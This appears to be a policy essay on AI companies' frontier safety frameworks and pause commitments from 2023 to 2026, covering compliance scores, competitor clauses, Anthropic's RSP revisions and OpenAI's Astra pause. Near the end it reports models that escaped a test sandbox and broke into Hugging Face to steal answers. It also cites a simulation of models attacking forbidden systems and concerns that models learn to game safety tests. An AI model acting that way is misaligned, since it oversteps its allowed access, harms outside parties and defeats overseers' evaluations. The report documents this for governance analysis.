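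In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its protections. None of the eight commitments had included a promise to pause. The policy sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stronger protections than the one below.

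At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would decide for itself what level of severe risk was intolerable and publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it would test for and what safeguards it would then apply. If a company could not keep a risk below its own limit, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

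The published frameworks differed in how firmly they promised to stop development. Meta (2025) wrote that it would "stop development" of a model that crossed its highest risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached its "Critical" level, but only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) said that the response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting it on hold.

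Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so inexperience doesn't explain the whole shortfall, though the standard is demanding for an industry without decades of accidents behind it.

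### How well companies kept the White House commitments

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shared information about risks with the government. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

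The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

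Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they made no models of that kind.

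A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. High scores could also reflect things companies had other reasons to do. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but that information also helps advertise the models.

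Most companies gave their rivals no evidence that they were complying on weight security. That is still a problem for the norm, because conditional cooperators need to see others complying.

### Late and missing safety documents in 2025

Outsiders can check a promise to publish safety reports more easily, because a missing document is obvious. Companies usually publish a model card or system card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results.

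On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. It called the release experimental, published a short card three weeks later and added a fuller one at the end of April. Critics complained that the first card included too little information about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company, but because the commitments were voluntary, neither they nor the British government could penalise it for breaking them.

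When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. After criticism, it included the model in a public collection of safety test results the following month. Like Google, OpenAI disputed when the norm applied. Neither company argued that safety reports were unnecessary for its most advanced finished products.

Elon Musk's company xAI went further. It had published a draft safety framework in February and promised a final version within three months, but missed the deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4, which Musk called the smartest AI in the world, without a model card. This time people at rival companies objected. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Marks conceded that Anthropic and other companies had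 problems too, but said they at least did some testing before release and reported it.

Barak and Marks were speaking for themselves, and their employers imposed no penalty on xAI. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. xAI published the card and the final framework on 20 August.

Anthropic published its safety documents on time but changed one of its security standards. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a revision on 14 May 2025 that narrowed the standard for the third safety level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Anthropic announced the change, so it was a public revision rather than a breach, but critics objected that the company had relaxed a rule just before it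 took effect.

Late reports did not become standard practice. In November 2025, Google and xAI published safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 at about the time they released the models. Criticism may have helped, but new laws in the European Union and California had also given companies a reason to publish on time.

### What the competitor clauses allowed

Anthropic's original exception was narrow. A footnote in its 2023 policy covered a case in which a clearly malicious actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

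Otherwise, to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models when it measured how much danger its own added. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, the company wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

A year later Anthropic largely abandoned this position. It still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But in a new footnote, it said it might lower its own safeguards if another leading developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The exception no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to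 be imminent.

Google was vaguer about what would free it from its commitments. In February 2025, it warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in September, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), as revised that month, introduced the argument that if rivals' similarly capable models had few protections, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

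Under Meta's definition of danger, a model reached the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. On the most natural reading, a model that could help build a weapon would fall below the threshold if a rival's model could help just as much.

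Meta promised not to release models that gave attackers "significant uplift", even if other models did the same. But it described measuring uplift by comparison with people who already had textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A dangerous model from a competitor would therefore make Meta's next one look safer on this test too.

OpenAI set the most conditions for reducing its safeguards. Under its April 2025 framework, it could do so only after rigorously confirming that another company had released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It also had to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other company's.

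| Policy | What triggers the exception | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A malicious actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Its reasons, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A leading developer at or near a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The overall level of risk, including its own; it must also press the US government to regulate |
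| Google, February 2025 | Other companies not adopting similar protocols | Google's internal safety councils | Nothing specific to the exception |
| Google, September 2025 | Similarly capable public models with weak safeguards | An unnamed "governance function" | Nothing specific to the exception |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another way to carry out the same attack | A leadership team | Nothing specific to the exception |
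| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed release without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | That it has made the change, and evidence that it is still more protective |

No company appears to have publicly invoked its clause by January 2026. The clauses still mattered because every competitor could learn from them that the promises were conditional. Rivals usually have to guess what it would take for an actor to abandon a norm, but Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that one serious defector might be enough.

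The companies also judged for themselves whether the condition was met, as the flu laboratories did with their outbreak exception. OpenAI would at least have had to share its evidence, which others could then have disputed.

### How small additions become a large risk

Suppose a company releases an unprotected model that creates 10 units of risk. Three competitors each have a model that would add almost no risk with full safeguards but 2 units with weaker ones. The first competitor weakens its safeguards, reasoning that 2 units is a small increase, only 20 per cent of the existing 10. The second then adds 17 per cent to a total of 12, and the third adds 14 per cent to a total of 14. The total reaches 16 units, 60 per cent more than the unprotected model created alone, although each competitor could truthfully call its own contribution small.

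Each exception raises the baseline, which makes the next one look acceptable. This may not reverse even if the original offender reforms. If the unprotected model disappears, the three competitors together still create 6 units, and each can point out that the other two account for most of it. The clauses include no steps for restoring safeguards.

OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" would limit the damage less than it seems. If one company added 10 units of risk and its three competitors added 9 each, each competitor would still be safer than the first company, but the four together would add 37. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is more useful, provided that companies apply it to all the exceptions together. If each competitor applies it only to its own 2 units, the total can still reach 16.

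Real risks do not always add up this way. A terrorist who needs only one model to design a weapon gains little from having four equally helpful ones, so the true total might stay close to 10. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, each poorly controlled model is a separate chance of disaster, and the risks should add up almost in full.

### Why companies wanted the exceptions

The companies mainly argue that restraint by one of them achieves little if the others carry on. Google called safety a "global public good" and argued that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which noted that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors accept weaker safeguards. Customers might move to those competitors, leaving the careful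 company with less money for safety research and less influence over the industry.

This defence is strongest for misuse. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company adds little safety by refusing to answer the same question. The defence is weaker for loss of control, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model safer. The clauses mostly relied on the same reasoning for both risks.

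A conditional promise may also be more honest. If a company would abandon its safeguards under enough competitive pressure, a promise without exceptions would mislead everyone who relied on it. An exception published in advance lets governments see that the promise will not hold by itself. Anthropic's 2024 clause also committed the company to ask for regulation if it lowered its safeguards.

In theory, the clauses could even discourage the first breach. A company would have less reason to cut corners if it knew that its rivals would quickly do the same and end its advantage. But their retaliation would also increase the risk to the public and to competitors that had kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues report researchers' concern that such provisions could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

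### Standards that slip without an open breach

Competitor clauses cover the case where a company weakens its safety promises because a rival does something reckless. But standards can also slip inside each company, through small departures that everyone involved considers reasonable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

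Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, managers became more confident that the damage was acceptable. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, the burden of proof had shifted from the people who wanted to launch to the people who wanted to delay.

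Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. Competition makes safety work look like a delay. When a model causes no disaster, its tests seem good enough, although they may have missed the danger. Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the executives who decide on a release. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own policies, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the official safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

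On this account, a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still become less safe, because the drift changes what the procedures accept. This can happen without anyone breaking a promise or intending to. Fazal and Gunitsky describe a similar way for an international norm to die slowly, through small infractions that nobody punishes, but other states can at least see those infractions.

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on three well-documented disasters: *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations presumably relax a rule without an accident, sometimes because the rule was too strict, and those cases get no official inquiry. The comparison gives AI companies a reason to look for drift, but it is little help in estimating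 how likely a catastrophe is.

The two explanations predict different patterns. If open breaches are the main reason norms weaken, companies should weaken their promises soon after a prominent rival breaks one and cite that rival as the reason. If drift matters more, they should weaken them at different times and for internal reasons, especially when a rule could delay a product.

The evidence from 2025 mostly fits drift. Google's excuse was that its model was experimental, and OpenAI's was that its model was not at the frontier. Neither excuse depended on what a competitor had done. Between February and August, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes and point out that without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something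 or merely lowered its standards.

Google's September revision fits both explanations, because it made rivals' weak safeguards a reason to accept more risk even if no rival had broken a promise. The criticism of Grok 4 is the best evidence that drift had not gone very far. If releasing a leading model without a safety report had already become normal, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to complain when xAI did it.

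## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Until February 2026, AI companies had weakened their safety promises mostly through footnotes and definitions. That month, Anthropic openly weakened its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it and left that commitment out.

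Anthropic was prominent because its models were among the best available and it had written the first frontier safety framework. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. If one company's retreat can lead the rest of an industry to abandon its promises, Anthropic's should have had a good chance of doing so.

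### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Under the old policy, Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model until the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 splits those safeguards into two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks all leading developers would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

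The two lists are similar for dangers that Anthropic already guards against. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, Anthropic will keep its existing protections, which include programs that screen requests and answers. The lists differ more for a model that could help experts create something far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models from theft by well-resourced attackers, but it promises only to apply its own existing protections more widely and to advise policymakers.

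| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment of the dangerous model | No general promise to stop |
| Existing protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by states | Required for more dangerous models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
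| Rivals with weak safeguards | A reason Anthropic may lower its own | A reason it does not promise more to begin with |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of the protections it already had. It weakened its promises about future models, but one of those promises was close to taking effect. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do a junior researcher's job. Crossing that threshold would have obliged it to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk for its newest model the same day, so outsiders still had information about the risk but lost a standard that the company would have had to meet.

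Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of part of the assessment.

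If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution small, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. These requirements improve on the earlier competitor clauses, most of which required no such explanation. But version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, and Anthropic decides whether either condition applies.

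The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as "hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Nonbinding goals can evidently produce some safety work, but Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require holding back a product.

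### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic does promise to delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case about its own models. It will then wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

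Under the clause it adopted in 2024, Anthropic would keep its safeguards unless it found a careless rival. Under the appendix, it promises stronger safeguards only if its rivals are demonstrably careful or far behind. That leaves out a close race in which one company is careless, or in which nobody can tell who is careful. Uncertainty about rivals, which used to favour restraint, therefore now favours continuing development.

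Suppose four rivals all have excellent safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If the chances are independent, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the other 59 per cent of cases, Anthropic would have no duty to match them, even though all four had excellent safeguards.

The problem would be worse if every company adopted the same appendix. Each would wait for the others to prove that they were being careful, so one would have to go first. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it hopes that companies will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety and intends to do so itself. A candid Risk Report could be one such demonstration.

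### Four revisions and a threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

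The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the appendix does not cover. Other companies can't rely on this statement of intent as they could on a promise. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose where it has removed material from a public report, but Anthropic now has to show the complete report to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

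The most important changes concerned the threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers were unsure whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 specified faster progress. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, the threshold requires an 81-fold improvement in one year, which would normally take two.

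Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that other obstacles might keep offsetting the help from AI, so that progress never accelerated. The reasoning is plausible, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But when a company redefines a limit as it gets closer to reaching it, outsiders have reason to suspect that it is gradually weakening its commitments.

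Anthropic was close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

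According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. Reaching the threshold now commits Anthropic to security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development, and other work on its Roadmap. Anthropic also told investors that it was still considering the implications.

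### The case for dropping the promise, and the case against

Anthropic's argument has three premises: that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, that a company that pauses alone loses influence without making the world safer, and that a modest promise a company will keep is better than a bold one it won't.

Few critics reject the claim that AI safety is a collective action problem. Williams and Freund accept it, but they think that if Anthropic believes only rules for everyone can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for them. Anthropic blames the political climate, in which the American government has put competitiveness ahead of safety. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as writing that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

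Some critics replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that politicians might take a pause more seriously if the leading companies said it was possible and desirable. Karnofsky fears that asking for too much could backfire. He also thinks the past few years have been more discouraging for people who want an immediate pause than for those who want rules tied to particular dangers.

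Anthropic has since made its own proposals for legislation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read blog about AI, discussed a leaked draft of a bill by the company. He thought it was not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to outline legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

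The second premise, about influence, is easier to dispute. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei describes one way a leading company can improve the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He believes a company can influence others more strongly in this way when it is ahead.

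A company can also influence others by pausing. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible signal that a leading company considers the danger serious, and might push governments and rivals to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying the model's release would not have the same effect. A company that pauses gives up money, so its warning is harder to dismiss as marketing.

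The value of Anthropic's influence also depends on whether the company can do enough with it. Mowshowitz considers its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. Anthropic's argument is strongest if its methods can solve the safety problem and most of its rivals' methods can't.

Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 of its policy that no company had yet paused alone while careless rivals moved ahead. It changed the policy because it expected that situation to arise. Acting early gave everyone notice, but it also meant nobody learned whether other companies would have followed if Anthropic had paused. Some critics said the company's leaders were poor judges of whether it should stop, because they stood to become very rich if it kept growing. Their financial interest doesn't refute their argument, but it is a reason to want an independent check on it.

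For the third premise, Williams and Freund compare the options Anthropic would have if it could not prepare the safeguards in time. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could invoke its exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could withdraw the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, and think the old policy also had the bad effect of discouraging Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards.

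The incentive matters more when test results are unclear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and slower laboratory trials are out of date by the time they finish. A company in this position can reach the more convenient conclusion without lying.

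Yet Anthropic's own account includes good evidence for binding promises. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better ways of blocking dangerous requests, because it had to meet the standard before releasing certain models. Breaking a public promise is also embarrassing, even for a company tempted to do it. By withdrawing the promise in advance, Anthropic avoided that embarrassment but gave up some of the pressure to be ready on time. The Roadmap is supposed to replace that pressure, but missing one of its goals does not delay a model.

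Others objected that the company was being honest too late. Several people in online discussions said Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and one recalled more than a dozen such conversations. They argued that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever it wanted, it should have called it a plan. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his own writing had discussed exceptions for cases where rivals were careless.

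Both sides may be reporting accurately, since a company's staff can sincerely describe a promise as firmer than its text. Trust suffers about as much either way. Williams and Freund expect Anthropic to regain trust only by doing what the new policy requires.

### A breach, a revision or the use of an exception

Anthropic publicly revised its policy in February 2026 and does not appear to have broken the old one. A breach would have required it to train or release a model that the old policy prohibited, and it changed the rules before it had clearly reached that point. It made the change under its general power to amend the policy, not under its 2024 exception for careless rivals.

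The International Law Commission's considerations for states that withdraw a declaration help assess how serious the revision was. Anthropic has a good defence on the terms of the promise, because it had always reserved the right to change the policy. It is less clear whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. Politicians had lost interest in regulation, but competition between AI companies was no surprise, since Anthropic had warned of a "race to the bottom" in 2023.

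The most disputed point is how much people relied on the promise. Critics said some people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true but said he had seen few specific examples. Employees who joined because of the promise would have a stronger complaint than rival companies, which had been able to read the exception since 2024.

Anthropic also disputed the norm's validity by arguing that no company should have to stop alone. It still supported a collective version of the norm, in which the whole industry would adopt strict safeguards together. Google and OpenAI had disputed only how a norm applied when they argued in 2025 that particular models did not require a safety report. Research on international norms suggests that attacks on a norm's validity do more damage than disputes about its application, but it offers less evidence about a challenger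 that wants to replace the norm with a stronger one.

### Whether other companies followed

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything comparable to the Risk Reports. A July 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave that worry some support. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause, and one of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat.

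In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, so it is likely to regard the loss of a pause pledge as serious. Its reading of the policies may still be accurate. But a finding that four companies weakened their pledges cannot show that one caused the others to do so, and a reviewer's opinion about the cause is weaker evidence than the policies themselves.

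In 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI made their promises depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic didn't withdraw its promise until February 2026, so its withdrawal can't have caused those changes.

Anthropic broadened its own exception in a footnote in October 2024, before the other three companies published theirs, so this earlier change may have influenced them. The footnote attracted far less attention than version 3.0. The companies could also have all taken the idea from Karnofsky, who had recommended such exceptions in earlier writing and pointed to sample wording from METR. Any company that feared being undercut could also have thought of one itself.

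Only changes made after February 2026 can show whether Anthropic's withdrawal led other developers to withdraw similar promises. Google DeepMind published a new framework in April, but this is weak evidence because Google had also revised its framework in February and September 2025, and the April version followed after the same seven-month interval. Google also had little left to withdraw, since its February 2025 framework had made no firm promise to put a dangerous model on hold.

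Meta had more to give up because its 2025 framework did promise to stop, although few models would have crossed its narrow threshold. If Meta's second version weakened that promise, the change would be the best candidate for an effect of Anthropic's example. It would still be a single case, and Meta could have had its own reasons.

New laws gave every company one such reason. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so developers have an incentive to promise only what they are sure they can do. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, but any company could have responded to the law by replacing "will" with "may", even if Anthropic had never changed its policy.

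The evidence of contagion would be stronger if a company cited Anthropic's decision or adopted its argument about stopping alone. It would also help to know whether the other eight companies with frameworks weakened theirs at the same rate. Anthropic's influence would be much more plausible if companies that had modelled their policies closely on Anthropic's weakened them sooner than the rest.

Anthropic can't easily dismiss the charge altogether, because it takes some credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks within months of its first one, and Amodei maintains that a leading company can get others to raise their standards. A company with that much influence could presumably also lead others to lower them. The evidence that Anthropic raised standards elsewhere has the same weakness, though, since it also consists largely of one company acting and others doing something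 similar later.

Weaker promises do not always lead to less restraint. OpenAI paused in August 2026, a month after the index appeared. On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back its next model.

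## AI slowdowns and government agreements after the promises weakened

By mid-2026, the leading AI companies' written promises to pause dangerous models were weaker than they had been a year earlier. Yet between July and December, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work on safety grounds, more than 1,200 AI employees asked for ways to slow the whole industry, and six companies signed a safety agreement with the White House. It is hard to call this a return to earlier levels of compliance, because the old promises had hardly been tested. No leading company appears to have announced such a pause before 2026.

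### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown, since each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

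The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. A day later, Mowshowitz put the total at 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was conspicuously missing.

By one count that Mowshowitz cites, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. He thought the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an online copy of the list from the first day, shows 267 of the 1,134 signatories as anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared trouble at work even though the request was mild.

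The statement probably changed what AI researchers thought their colleagues approved of. In the experiments around Donald Trump's 2016 election, people became more willing to express a view once they learned how many others shared it. In August, a researcher who wanted to argue for a delay could point to senior people at rival companies who had just agreed that one might be necessary. But the statement gave companies no reason to expect their rivals to slow down.

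Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording was much too soft. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it was safe. Mowshowitz shared some of his concerns but thought milder wording had won more signatures.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treated the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". If he meant that every company would keep to a slowdown as long as the others did, the companies are in an assurance game, and proof that the others are slowing down matters more than penalties. The signatories' complaint about competitive pressure is consistent with either game.

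### OpenAI's pause and the Astra model

A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed a serious security incident. During a hacking test, two of its models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

OpenAI's promise to halt work on a "Critical" model depended on the model's abilities rather than incidents. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

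On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, while work that met them could continue.

On 18 August, OpenAI revealed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development for safety reasons.

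On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI also said in the post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. By October people outside the company were using the model under the name GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a successor in mid-November.

OpenAI therefore never had to halt all work on a model it had formally classed as Critical. It halted only part of the work while it was unsure of the classification, and once it was sure, it judged that the safeguards were ready. This may be how the framework was supposed to work, since the promised halt was always temporary. But OpenAI itself decided when the evidence and the safeguards were strong enough, so nobody outside the company could have held it to a longer delay. In its favour, OpenAI restricted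 Astra on suspicion alone, and its two-week pause also covered other models.

The pause was expensive, although OpenAI has not published a total. It wrote that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring also uses extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it checks (inference means running a model rather than training it). If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, it would need about 10 per cent more computing power for inference overall. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but lost time may have mattered more. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly traded.

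OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included a simulation based on the July incident. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models from that incident, tried to attack forbidden systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that training may simply teach models to do well on safety tests, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

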